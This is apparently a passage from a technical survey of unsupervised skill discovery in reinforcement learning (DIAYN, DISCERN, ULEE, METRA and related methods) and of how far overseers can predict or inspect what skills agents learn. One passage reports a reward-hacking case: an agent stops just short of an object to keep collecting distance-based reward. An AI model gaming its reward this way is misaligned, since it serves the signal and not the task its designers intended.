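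The method still relied on some rewards written by people. Jabri and colleagues chose which trained models to test based on how well they performed on ten separate validation tasks. They say some check of this kind is necessary because progress on self-made tasks doesn't guarantee progress on the tasks people care about.

They also tried using only a discriminator, as DIAYN does. The policy collapsed to one or two behaviours, and the tasks became minor variations on them. A tiny change of position alters many pixels in a camera image, so the discriminator can tell nearly identical skills apart. This is the same weakness as in the example of the adjacent floor tiles, and it is easier to exploit with images.

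One failure came from the test reward, which increased as the agent got closer to the object. The agent sometimes stopped just short of the object to keep collecting reward. Jabri and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between the practised tasks and the test, but it is also an ordinary case of reward hacking. Practising without a written reward did not protect the agent from a flaw in the reward it received later.

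### Goals as images

*Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018) introduces DISCERN, a method that uses images from the agent's own past as goals. DISCERN keeps 1,024 of these images in a buffer. At the start of each episode, it draws one at random and gives it to a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the target state as an input. The agent then has a fixed number of steps to reproduce what the image shows.

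Warde-Farley and colleagues describe training as a game between an imitator and a teacher. The imitator is the policy, which receives the goal image and acts. The teacher is a learned model that must infer from the final state alone which image the imitator received. Both do better when the teacher guesses correctly. This is the cooperative game from DIAYN with an image in place of a random code, and its objective is a lower bound on the mutual information between the goal and the final state.

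The teacher turns every image into an *embedding*, a short list of numbers, and measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. This similarity, ℓ, runs from −1 to 1. The teacher compares the final state with the true goal g and with K decoys from the buffer, and gives the true goal a probability of

q = exp(βℓ_g) / [exp(βℓ_g) + Σ exp(βℓ_k)],

where the sum runs over the decoys. The experiments used four decoys and β = 5. If the final state has a similarity of 0.8 to the goal and 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1 to the decoys, the teacher gives the goal a probability of about 0.90. Training adjusts the embedding to raise this probability.

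The policy's reward is simply ℓ_g, or zero if ℓ_g is negative, and it arrives only at the end of the episode. If the first decoy looked as much like the final state as the goal does, the teacher's probability would fall to 0.49, but the reward would still be 0.8. Warde-Farley and colleagues preferred this reward because it does not fluctuate with the choice of decoys.

The buffer changes as the agent learns. In the simpler of two versions, each new observation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of replacing a randomly chosen image. At that rate, about half the original images will have been replaced after 710,000 steps. An image from a place the early policy could not reach can enter the buffer once the agent gets there, so the goals tend to become harder without anyone planning it. The other version favours images whose pixels differ from those already stored, and this greatly increased the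 range of states in the buffer.

In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine among fish. DISCERN learned to put the submarine where it was in the goal image and to ignore the fish. The agent can't control the fish, so their positions don't help the teacher identify the goal, and the learned embedding leaves them out. A reward based on pixel distance would also depend on where the fish were. DISCERN reached a large share of its goals in both *Seaquest* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, where success meant that the character's distance from its goal position was within 10% of the playable area in each direction. None of the alternatives, including pixel distance, did so reliably.

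DISCERN also relabelled a quarter of its attempts, treating the place where each one ended as its goal so that it counted as a success. Without relabelling, the agent reached 11.4% of goals in *Seaquest* and 8% in *Montezuma's Revenge*. With relabelling but no learned reward, it reached 12% and 11.4%, about as many as an agent that moved at random.

On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies and mechanisms, DISCERN did better than the alternatives on several tasks but not all. In cartpole, where a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top, the agent learned to match the position of the cart but not the angle of the pole. In DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional world seen in first person, it learned to match roughly where the wall and the horizon appeared in the goal image, but it did not learn to go to the place shown.

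The embedding determines which parts of a goal image count, and a person would have to test the agent on many images to learn which parts those are. Anyone who saw only those goal images would probably have assumed that the agent was meant to balance the pole or go to that spot in the maze.

### Goals of intermediate difficulty

DISCERN picks its goals at random, so the agent can spend time on goals it has already mastered or cannot reach. Many researchers have tried to avoid this by choosing goals of intermediate difficulty. Some train a network to generate such goals, and in asymmetric self-play one agent sets challenges for another. Most of these methods judge difficulty by the agent's immediate performance.

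Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, judges it by how well the agent does after some practice. The method, ULEE, trains a policy with a memory that nobody tells what the goal is. The policy has a series of episodes in one environment to find out from the rewards, and the difficulty of goal g is

d(g) = 1 − (success rate in the last few episodes).

The experiments calculated a goal's difficulty from the last five episodes. A goal that the agent reaches in four of them has a difficulty of 0.2, however often the agent failed earlier.

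ULEE repeats these steps:

1. A separate goal-search policy explores the environment for two episodes of 256 steps. Every fifteenth state it visits becomes a candidate goal, which makes about 35.
2. A difficulty predictor, trained on recent goals and their results, estimates d for each candidate.
3. The program picks at random among candidates with a predicted difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9. If there are none, it picks from the whole list.
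4. The main policy practises the chosen goal, and its success rate becomes new training data for the predictor.
5. The goal-search policy trains with the predicted difficulty of the states it visits as its reward.

The goal-search policy is adversarial because it gets more reward for finding goals that the main policy fails to reach. The upper limit of 0.9 excludes goals that seem impossible for the main policy to reach.

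Pappalardo tested ULEE in XLand-MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds with several rooms. The rules for objects vary from one world to the next. For example, picking up an object may turn it into another. After 5 billion steps of practice, the agent faced new worlds with goals it had not set itself. Within 20 episodes, it reached more than twice as many goals as either random behaviour or DIAYN on all three benchmarks. Its average return rose up to threefold over 30 episodes. However, on two of the benchmarks, it earned no reward on 60% of the tasks.

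The comparison may be unfair to DIAYN, which had only 10 skills and could adapt only by trying them all and keeping the best, while ULEE's policy practised adapting from the start. Removing parts of ULEE is a better test of its goal selection. When random exploration replaced the goal-search policy, the agent improved at first and then stagnated. Measuring difficulty after practice instead of immediately improved results, and helped more on the harder benchmarks.

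The designer's definition of a goal made a large difference too. In the main version, a goal is the number of objects of each kind that should be on the grid. In another, it is the exact layout of the grid and the agent's position. Pappalardo trained ULEE and DIAYN with each definition, then tested them on standard MiniGrid tasks.

| Test task | ULEE, object counts | ULEE, exact layout | DIAYN, object counts | DIAYN, exact layout |
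|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cross an empty 16×16 room | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

The figures are average returns, and some vary widely between training runs, particularly for the empty room. ULEE became fairly good at unlocking doors when its goals were object counts but hardly learned to when they were exact layouts, although neither kind of goal mentions doors. A likely reason is that walking across a room changes the agent's position but not the number of objects, so only exact-layout goals reward it.

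Agents can also explore without a series of increasingly difficult goals. *Demystifying The Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-Conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that trains towards a single goal, so a person would have one goal to check. The agent can solve long tasks with no outside reward and no easier goals along the way.

### What a person could inspect

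*Is this machine playing?* (2026) observes that even when agents choose their own goals, an engineered signal or generator defines progress. People can inspect that signal or generator, but they can't tell from it which goals the agent will practise. To find out, they have to look at the goals themselves, and what they can look at depends on the method.

| Method | What a person can see of a practice goal | What remains hard to see | How a person directs the trained agent |
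|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN tasks with MAML | A code number | Which states earn reward | By supplying a reward |
| CARML | The trajectories in a cluster | Which features hold the cluster together | By supplying a reward |
| DISCERN | An image | Which parts of the image count | By supplying an image |
| ULEE | Object counts or a layout, and a difficulty score | How the agent will bring the result about | By supplying a reward |

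A code number doesn't describe the task it labels, but a person can plot where the reward for that code is high, as Gupta and colleagues did with positions and speeds. The person has to choose which state variables to plot. A plot of the ant's position, for example, would not show that a task rewards falling over. Jabri and colleagues mapped the trajectories in each cluster, which gave a fair description of what the agent was practising. In some clusters the agent headed for a particular area, and in others it swept the room.

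ULEE's goals are the most exact. For example, a goal can require two yellow balls and no red pyramid, which a person can read and a program can check. Reading every goal would be impractical, because 5 billion steps at 5,120 steps per goal is about 977,000 goals. But someone who never wanted the agent to practise destroying keys could write a filter that rejects any goal with fewer keys than the starting layout. The agent could still destroy a key while pursuing another goal if it could replace the key before the end.

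The difficulty score is useful for training but gives an overseer very little information about what a goal involves. A goal with a score of 0.6 might involve tidying a room or wrecking it. ULEE would be equally likely to select either, and it would drop a harmless goal once the agent had mastered it. Pappalardo suggests that models trained on images and text could propose goals closer to what people want. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for virtual worlds that trains on tasks written in words. Google's Gemini model sets the tasks and scores the attempts.

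Inspecting the practice goals would cover only part of what the agent may do later. DISCERN's policy takes a goal as input, so a person can give it a goal image and watch what it does. The policies from MAML, CARML and ULEE take no goal as input and are built to adapt to whatever reward they are given next. The agent that stopped short of its target had only four episodes with the new reward, so a person would have had very little time to notice and correct the flaw.

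## What the mathematics says about which skills are learned

People can also try to predict an agent's skills before training by working out which behaviours would score best under its objective. In very small environments they can do this exactly. The results narrow down the set of skills as a whole more than they narrow down any single skill.

### Dividing a grid

Eysenbach and colleagues work out the best DIAYN skills for a grid of N by N squares. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an outer wall. It has two equally likely skill codes, and its episodes last so long that the starting square makes no difference. In one optimal solution, the agent roams the top half of the grid under code 1 and the bottom half under code 2. An observer who sees the agent on any square then knows the code, so the mutual information between square and code is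 ln 2, the maximum for two codes.

The main text of the DIAYN paper calls the even division the unique optimum, but the proof in its appendix shows only that it is an optimum. Dividing the squares into left and right halves does equally well, and so does swapping the codes in either arrangement. To maximize mutual information alone, it is enough that no square belongs to both skills. An agent that sat in one corner under code 1 and in the opposite corner under code 2 would also reach ln 2. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in a maze, where four skills score ln 4 whether each covers one square or two.

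DIAYN's bonus for random actions breaks some of these ties. To stay in a corner, the agent can choose only between the two moves that run into walls, so its action entropy is at most ln 2. An agent that roams half the grid can use all four moves, except along the border between the halves. With DIAYN's usual weight of 0.1, the bonus is about 0.07 nats below its maximum for an agent that stays in a corner, but less than 0.01 nats below it for one that roams half of a 10-by-10 grid.

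Because this penalty arises at the border, the objective favours skills with short borders. In a long, narrow room, the best two skills cover one end each. If a doorway joins two rooms, the border tends to fall at the doorway. A person with a floor plan could therefore guess roughly where the skills will divide a building, but not which code will go with which region, because the codes are interchangeable. There are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to match 50 codes to 50 regions.

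Trained agents do not always divide the space evenly. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that DIAYN agents in grid environments often kept to corners or other easily recognised places.

### The set of reachable behaviours

For a more general analysis, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, describe each policy by its *state distribution*, which is how often the policy visits each state. For a state s it is

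ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s),

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, and γ is the discount factor. The values add up to 1 over all states.

Suppose a machine has three levers. The agent pulls one, and the machine produces outcome A, B or C. If only the outcomes count as states, each lever's state distribution is just the probabilities of A, B and C when that lever is pulled.

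| Lever | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between levers 1 and 2 has the distribution (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), halfway between the two levers' distributions. By mixing all three levers in different proportions, it can reach any point in the triangle whose corners are the three levers' distributions, and no point outside it. In larger environments, the reachable distributions form a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape like a triangle or a cube but usually with many more dimensions. Each corner, or *vertex*, is the distribution of at least one policy that involves no randomness.

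If a person later supplies a reward r(s), the policy's expected reward is Σ ρ(s) r(s). This sum is linear in ρ, so some vertex of the polytope always achieves the highest expected reward. Each vertex is also the best choice for some reward. On the machine, lever 1 is best for a person who wants A, lever 2 for one who wants B, and lever 3 for one who wants C.

### Which vertices become skills

The connection with skill learning comes from another way to write the mutual information:

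I(S; Z) = Σ p(z) KL(ρ(s | z) ‖ ρ(s)).

Here ρ(s | z) is the state distribution of skill z, and ρ(s) is the average of these distributions over all skills. The mutual information is the average divergence of a skill's state distribution from ρ(s). Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the agent chooses both its skills and how often to use each one. Under that assumption, the agent maximizes the mutual information by using only the vertices farthest from ρ(s).

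On the machine, the best agent uses levers 1 and 2 equally often, and the average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The divergence of lever 1 from this average is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.31 nats,

and lever 2 has the same value by symmetry. For lever 3 it is

0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04 nats.

If the agent used all three levers equally often, the mutual information would fall from 0.31 to 0.22. The best agent therefore never learns to pull lever 3. A person who later wanted C and used the best learned skill would get it 10% of the time, whereas lever 3 would produce it 20% of the time. The optimum would include lever 3 only if it produced C more than about 40% of the time, with A and B sharing the rest equally.

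Every learned skill lies at a vertex, so it is optimal for some reward. This rules out aimless blends of several behaviours, but the reward may be one that nobody wants. For example, falling over is optimal when the reward is for lying on the floor.

All the skills in use also lie at the same divergence from the average, as levers 1 and 2 do, and this limits how many there can be. In an environment with |S| states, the average distribution has |S| − 1 free values, because its values must add up to 1. The common divergence is one more unknown, which makes |S| in total. Each skill adds an equation that these unknowns must satisfy, so |S| skills determine them all, and one more would fit only by coincidence, as can happen in very symmetrical environments, for example. Without such a coincidence, an agent has at most |S| distinct skills, and any extra codes repeat behaviours it already has. It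 may also have fewer, as on the machine, where there are three states but only two skills.

The number of vertices can be far larger, up to |A|^|S| for |A| actions. A 5-by-5 grid with five actions can have as many as 3 × 10¹⁷ vertices, but an agent can normally learn at most 25 skills there. In general, an agent that maximises mutual information will therefore miss some optimal policies, even with more codes. Rewarding codes that can be recognised from states and actions together does not solve the problem either. In one example with three states, Eysenbach and colleagues found that this still covered only three of the six vertices. They knew of no practical method that finds every vertex.

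### A good place to start learning

The average of the skills has a use that the separate skills lack. Eysenbach and colleagues imagine an agent that starts from some state distribution ρ. An adversary picks a reward, and the agent moves to a new distribution ρ* at a cost of

regret + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ).

Regret here is the reward the agent loses by falling short of the best policy, whereas in the meta-learning argument it was the number of episodes needed to find a goal. The second term penalises moving away from the starting point, and the agent picks ρ* to minimise the total. By the theorem, the best starting point against such an adversary is the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information. The worst-case total then equals the mutual information.

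The agent can always move all the way to an optimal vertex, which removes the regret and leaves only a penalty equal to the vertex's divergence from ρ. For any vertex, the adversary can find a reward that gives the agent no option with a lower total of regret and divergence, so it chooses such a reward for the vertex farthest from ρ. The best starting point is therefore the one whose farthest vertex is as close as possible. Maximising mutual information pushes the skills apart, but it also places their average at exactly this point.

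On the machine, if an agent starts from the average of levers 1 and 2, the difficulty of switching is at most 0.31. If it starts with lever 1 alone, the difficulty of switching to lever 2 is 1.46. Switching from the average to lever 3 has a difficulty of only 0.04, even though no skill uses that lever. By this measure, a behaviour the agent never learned can still be easy to pick up later.

But the adaptation step is highly idealised. The agent moves directly from one state distribution to another, as if it knew how each change in its policy would affect the states it visits. A real agent adjusts its network's weights and has to explore to find out what the changes do. Eysenbach and colleagues describe their model as "somewhat unrealistic". In practice, people using DIAYN usually pick the skill that scores best on the new task and train it further, and the theorem gives no guarantee for this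 procedure.

### Where the theory and the practice differ

The gridworld result differs from the polytope analysis because the gridworld agent has only two codes, while the analysis allows any number. Roaming over half a grid does not lie at a vertex, because it is an average of narrower behaviours, such as stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares. With two codes, however, an agent that roams one half of the grid under each code already reaches the maximum mutual information of ln 2. With more codes, it could increase the mutual information by giving each narrow behaviour its own code. On a 4-by-4 grid, using eight separate pairs of squares would raise it to at least ln 8.

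Robots are usually in the second situation. The simulated ant has practically unlimited states, so a limit of one skill per state has no effect on an agent with 50 codes. The agent reaches the maximum once all 50 behaviours are perfectly recognisable, and an enormous number of sets of behaviours would achieve this.

Ji and colleagues prove a sharper result for the case with no limit on the codes. If the maximum mutual information is finite, every optimal agent has the same average state distribution. On the machine, anyone who knew the probabilities could therefore predict that an optimal agent would produce C in 10% of episodes. Ji and colleagues also extend the result about vertices to continuous spaces, where optimal skills lie at the corresponding extreme points.

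DIAYN, however, fixes the number of codes and the probability of each. Suppose the agent at the machine has three equally likely codes, and ignore the bonus for random actions.

| What the three codes do | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|
| Each pulls a different lever | 0.22 |
| Two pull lever 1, one pulls lever 2 | 0.28 |
| One pulls lever 1, two pull lever 2 | 0.28 |

The best agent still ignores lever 3, but it now pulls one of the other two levers twice as often as the other. The objective does not determine which lever it pulls more often, so outcome A could happen in either 57% or 33% of episodes. A person who saw three codes might also expect three behaviours, but there are only two.

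Continuous states make the problem of the adjacent floor tiles worse. Ji and colleagues construct environments where arbitrarily many skills lead to distinct points inside a tiny region. Suppose 1,000 skills lead to different points within a centimetre of a central point. With a discount factor of 0.99, their mutual information is 6.84 nats, while 50 skills that each led to a different room would have only 3.87. Yet if a person's reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the expected rewards of the 1,000 skills differ by no more than 0.02, so the person has almost no useful choice among them despite the high mutual information. This is one reason some methods reward skills for moving far apart.

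Finally, the theorems assume perfect optimisation. In practice, skills share one network, which may be unable to represent some policies. Eysenbach and colleagues warn that this could leave holes in the set of reachable distributions or split it into separate pieces. Training may also stop at a set of skills that is good but not optimal. A trained agent that misses a predicted skill, or learns an unexpected one, therefore does not contradict the theorems.

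### What an overseer could work out

An overseer who knows the probabilities in a small environment can compute the best skills, although even this takes shortcuts. Ji and colleagues generated 500 random rewards for each starting square of their 5-by-5 grid, found a policy that maximised each one, and chose the skills from the results, rather than trying to list every vertex. Nobody has a complete table of probabilities for a walking robot, so the theory supports only a rough expectation that its skills will tend towards extremes and that behaviours close to the average may be missing.

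A small design change can lead an agent to learn a behaviour it previously didn't, so the absence of a behaviour is not a safeguard. Suppose an overseer wants to avoid outcome C and is reassured that the agent never learns to use lever 3. If the designer then changes the discriminator's input to show only whether C happened, levers 1 and 2 look identical, and the agent can make two skills distinguishable only by using lever 3 for one of them. The gain is only about 0.01 nats, but an exact optimiser would still do so. The overseer would have to redo the calculation after every change to the discriminator's input.

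State distributions also leave out the order of events. If the state records only a robot's position, a robot that circles a table clockwise and one that circles it anticlockwise can have the same state distribution. An overseer who predicted the distribution perfectly would still not know which way the robot would circle.

The objective may not even determine how often an agent takes an action that matters to the overseer. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a five-state environment in which one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works and two others reveal nothing. A DIAYN agent with two skills maximizes the objective as long as the skills end in different states. It can do so while taking the revealing action in any share of episodes from zero to half. Even if training had succeeded perfectly,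 an overseer who knew the objective and every rule of the environment could not predict that share.

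## What experiments in simulation found

Many different sets of skills can score equally well under the objective, so researchers have to train agents to find out which behaviours they learn. Most experiments use simple mazes or a few standard simulated bodies.

### What DIAYN's agents learned

The simplest agent that Eysenbach and colleagues trained was a point that starts in the centre of a box. With six codes, it learned six paths that lead away from one another. In another task, the agent moves a cart to keep a hinged pole upright. It succeeded under several codes, holding the cart at one place on the track under some and rolling it back and forth under others. In mountain car, the agent got the car up the hill under several codes, with a different run-up for each.

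The main experiments used the half-cheetah, the ant and the one-legged hopper. After training, Eysenbach and colleagues scored every skill on the usual benchmark for each body, which mainly rewards moving forward quickly.

| Body | What the skills do | Benchmark scores of the skills | Typical scores after training on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Balance, hop forwards or backwards, dive | From under 100 to at least 1,000 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
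| Half-cheetah | Run forwards or backwards, flip, fall over | About −100 for flips, far higher for running forwards, far lower for running backwards | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Ant | Jump, walk in curves, turn on the spot, flip onto its back | None above 1,000 | 700 to 2,000 |

The hopper's best skills scored as well as some agents trained on the benchmark itself. But the benchmark rewards the hopper for staying upright, and some of these skills stood still for the whole episode. The half-cheetah was a clearer success, because its highest-scoring skills ran forwards. The ant's benchmark gives a bonus for survival and a penalty for effort, so an untrained ant that does nothing scores close to 1,000, and no learned skill beat that. Most skills made the ant walk in arcs, and none made it walk in a straight line, perhaps because a curved path is just as easy to recognise as a straight one.

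Eysenbach and colleagues say that their method often solves benchmark tasks without receiving the task reward. Some of the learned skills do, but the researchers used the benchmark reward to find the ones that ran, after the agent had learned many behaviours. The result therefore does not mean that the agent discovered the goal of running. The discriminator's reward depends on whether a behaviour is recognisable, not on whether the agent runs or falls over.

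The rules of the simulation probably influenced the results too. The hopper's episode ends when it falls, so it usually earns more reward by staying up, although in some skills it fell over immediately. The half-cheetah's episode continues after a fall, so it can keep earning reward on the ground.

The skills were useful once a person supplied a task. Eysenbach and colleagues took the highest-scoring skill for each body and trained it further on the benchmark. It learned faster than a new policy on all three bodies, although this comparison doesn't count the time spent training without a reward. They also trained a second policy to choose among the skills. It chose a skill every 10 steps for a half-cheetah that had to jump hurdles and every 100 steps for an ant that had to visit waypoints. This worked better than three standard algorithms that learned the tasks from scratch.

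A person can also choose a skill by demonstration. Given a recording of the desired states, the program picks the code that, according to the discriminator, most likely produced them. On the half-cheetah, this reproduced standing upright, a flip and a faceplant, but not a handstand. In 600 tests on simpler tasks, using recordings from other training runs rather than from a person, a higher discriminator score predicted a closer match. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that a user in a safety-critical setting could refuse to run a skill with a low score. This check would help a user who already has a recording of the right behaviour, but it would not reveal what the other codes do.

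### Why the skills stay close to the start

Skills can be easy to recognise and still cover very little ground. Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, trace this to the reward. Suppose there are N equally likely codes and the discriminator is perfect. In a familiar state that only one skill visits, it gives the right code a probability of 1, so the reward is

ln 1 + ln N = ln N.

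In a state that no skill has visited, the discriminator has no evidence, so they assume that it gives every code a probability of 1/N. The reward is then

ln(1/N) + ln N = 0.

They get the same two values for methods like DADS, which predict states from codes. If the discriminator had an extra category for unknown states, the reward in those states would fall towards minus infinity.

With ten codes, for example, an agent that the discriminator recognises with 90% probability in its first room earns about 2.20 per step. Suppose the agent has 50 steps and needs 15 of them to cross unfamiliar ground to another room. It loses about 33 in reward while crossing. Even after the discriminator has learned to recognise it perfectly in the new room, it earns only 2.30 per step there, a gain of less than 4 over the remaining 35 steps, so the trip lowers its total reward.

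Campos and colleagues tested two methods, one resembling DIAYN and the other DADS, in a maze of 10 by 10 units with narrow openings between its rooms. The agent had ten codes and 50 steps per episode, and could sense its position but not the walls. Most skills stayed in the first room. Together they reached no farther than a policy with random weights, so training had mainly divided the area that policy already covered into recognisable parts.

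In practice, the reward for unseen states was not always zero. The DIAYN-like discriminator extended its division of the first room into places the agent had never been, so some codes had a high predicted reward there. With the DADS-like method, some skills had their highest reward in unexplored territory. Campos and colleagues attribute this to the bell-shaped distribution they used to model the states. The zero-reward argument therefore explains why an ideal discriminator would discourage exploration, but it cannot fully explain what happened in this maze.

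Their remedy, Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL), separates three jobs that DIAYN does at once:

1. The program collects states from across the environment, either with an exploration policy or from an *oracle*, a source that can supply any valid state.
2. A neural network compresses these states into a fixed number of codes and learns a model q(s | z) of the states that belong to each code.
3. The policy trains with the reward ln q(s | z), which no longer changes as the policy learns.

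In a 5-by-5 maze, the two older methods failed to reach the right-hand side, while EDL's skills covered the whole maze. EDL also depended less on where the agent started. In a long corridor, moving the start from the centre to the left completely changed the skills the older methods learned but barely changed EDL's. In the maze with narrow openings, however, the exploration policy failed as well. EDL covered that maze only with an oracle and a technique that stopped the policy from getting stuck behind walls on the way to its target.

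EDL's skills spread out because the designer asked for states from the whole maze. When the designer asked for states from only the right-hand side of another maze, all ten skills went there. Campos and colleagues present EDL as a better way to optimise the same mutual information, but maximising it doesn't require the skills to spread through the maze. Ten skills that stay in ten separate parts of the first room already reach ln 10, the highest value that ten codes allow.

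### A bonus for disagreement

With enough codes, the agent must leave the first room to maximize its objective. Strouse and colleagues used 128 codes in their grid of four rooms, where the agent can reach 103 squares by the end of an episode. Their discriminator receives only the final square, so it can distinguish at most 103 skills. Without a bonus, the agent learned fewer than 30 and barely left the first room, which contains roughly a quarter of the squares.

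DISDAIN, Strouse and colleagues' bonus for disagreement between discriminators, about tripled the number of skills, and the best runs reached about 90. Using several discriminators without the bonus helped only a little. To test whether the extra skills were useful, they chose each square in turn as a goal and ran the code most likely to end there according to the discriminator. Agents with more skills reached more of the goals.

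A simple bonus for rarely visited squares did about as well as DISDAIN in the grid. That bonus would not work in Atari games, where almost every image is new, so Strouse and colleagues compared DISDAIN there with a popular novelty bonus called random network distillation. Random network distillation did not significantly improve skill learning, and made it worse when the bonus was large enough to have an effect. DISDAIN did improve skill learning, and an agent that switched at random among its skills tended to score more points if it had trained with DISDAIN.

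DISDAIN was less successful in harder mazes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance*, divided each maze into 100 cells and counted the cells that the learned skills reached. The table gives averages over ten runs. DISCO-DANCE is their own method.

| Maze | DIAYN | DISDAIN | DISCO-DANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, no inner walls | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Point, narrow openings | 52.4 | 61.7 | 86.3 |
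| Ant, no inner walls | 72.7 | 70.1 | 98.9 |
| Ant, U-shaped | 46.8 | 45.8 | 68.3 |
| Ant, Π-shaped | 22.5 | 22.9 | 39.0 |

DISDAIN helped the point agent in the maze with narrow openings, but made almost no difference to the ant. Kim and colleagues argue that once a few skills have visited a new area, the discriminators agree about it and the bonus disappears, so skills still stuck elsewhere have no bonus to lead them out.

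DISCO-DANCE uses one skill to guide the others. The program takes a random walk from the end of each skill's path, and the skill whose walk reached the least-visited region becomes the guide. Skills that the discriminator cannot yet recognise receive a penalty for acting differently from the guide, and the penalty fades as they become recognisable. The method can also add codes during training. It covered more ground than DISDAIN in all the mazes with inner walls, but reached only 39% of the hardest ant maze.

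### Rewarding distance instead

A bonus for exploration leaves the original problem with mutual information in place, because skills that differ only slightly can still earn the maximum. LSD (2022), short for Lipschitz-constrained skill discovery, and METRA (2024) use rewards based on distance instead. Both learn a map φ that turns each state into a point in a space with a few dimensions. The code z is usually a direction in this space, and the reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

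r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

The dot product measures how far the agent moved in the direction of its code. Over an episode that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T, the intermediate positions cancel, and the total reward is

(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z.

Without a further rule, the map could make any small movement look enormous. LSD therefore limits the distance between two points on the map to the distance between the two states in their original coordinates. This works poorly with camera images, because the difference between two images says little about how far a robot has moved. METRA limits the distance by time instead. States that are one step apart can be at most 1 apart on the map:

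‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1.

For example, suppose an agent in a corridor has two codes, one for left and one for right. If it takes one step in the chosen direction and stops, an observer can identify the code from its final position. Taking 100 steps makes the code no easier to identify, so the mutual information is ln 2 either way. METRA's total reward, however, is at most 1 for one step but can reach 100 for 100 steps.

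Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, set out the general difference. Both approaches compare p(s, z), the actual joint distribution of states and codes, with p(s)p(z), the distribution if the two were unrelated:

mutual information = KL(p(s, z) ‖ p(s)p(z))

Wasserstein dependency = W(p(s, z), p(s)p(z)).

The Wasserstein distance W between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Unlike the KL divergence, it increases when the same skills end farther apart.

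METRA's distance-based reward encourages an agent with two codes to seek the states that take longest to reach in opposite directions on its map. An ant on an open plain would probably walk far away. In a room full of objects, an agent could also rearrange them, and the reward doesn't distinguish changes people want from changes they don't.

### Is METRA mutual information after all?

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that METRA's success does not require a new objective. ("MISL" stands for mutual information skill learning, and Eysenbach, the first author of the DIAYN paper, is a co-author.) They begin with a difference between METRA's theory and its program. In theory, every single step must satisfy the limit on distance. The program enforces the limit only on average:

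E[‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖²] ≤ 1.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the best map makes this average exactly 1. After 20 million steps of training on the ant, they measured an average of 0.9884. The values for individual steps were spread around that average, so the theory's limit on each step does not describe what METRA had learned.

They then compare METRA's method of learning the map with a *contrastive* lower bound on mutual information. With Δ = φ(s′) − φ(s), the bound is

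I(S, S′; Z) ≥ E[Δ · z] − E[ln E_z′[exp(Δ · z′)]].

The first term is large when a movement Δ on the map points in the direction of the current code. The second term subtracts a penalty for movements that also match codes z′ drawn at random. METRA has the same first term, but limits the average squared length of Δ instead of subtracting the penalty. The two approaches are nearly the same for short movements, because the penalty is approximately ‖Δ‖²/(2d) in a space with d dimensions. With d = 2, the predicted slope of the penalty against ‖Δ‖² is 0.25, and Zheng and colleagues measured 0.23. When they replaced METRA's way of learning the map with the contrastive bound, the ant covered as much ground as before.

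The policy is where METRA departs from mutual information. Its reward keeps the first term of the bound and drops the penalty. In two dimensions, a movement of length 1 in exactly the right direction earns 0.76 under the full bound and 1 under METRA. A movement of length 2 earns 1.18 under the full bound and 2 under METRA. The penalty therefore takes a larger share of the reward for long movements, and dropping it encourages the agent to travel. Zheng and colleagues call it an anti-exploration term. They show that the METRA reward is approximately a lower bound on

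I(S, S′; Z) − I(S, S′; Δ),

which is the information that a step gives about the code, minus the information that it gives about the movement on the map.

Their own method, contrastive successor features (CSF), learns the map with the contrastive bound and rewards the policy with Δ · z. Its critic predicts the agent's total future movement on the map as a vector, and the dot product of this vector with a code gives the expected reward for that code. CSF has three fewer settings to tune than METRA and one new one, a weight on the penalty when learning the map.

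Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks, with ten runs each. Four tasks used moving bodies, and two used a robot arm, one in a kitchen and one at a bin of objects. CSF explored about as widely as METRA on four tasks, more widely on the bin task and less widely with a four-legged robot. When the agent had to reach a given goal and stay there, CSF did better with the ant but worse with the four-legged robot, the humanoid and the kitchen. Both methods generally beat DIAYN and the other older methods, although all the methods were about equally good at reaching goals with the half-cheetah.

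Tests that changed one part of CSF at a time are more informative about the dispute. All of them measured how much ground the ant covered.

| Change to CSF | Result |
|---|---|
| Put the penalty back into the policy's reward, so that it maximises the full mutual-information bound | No useful skills |
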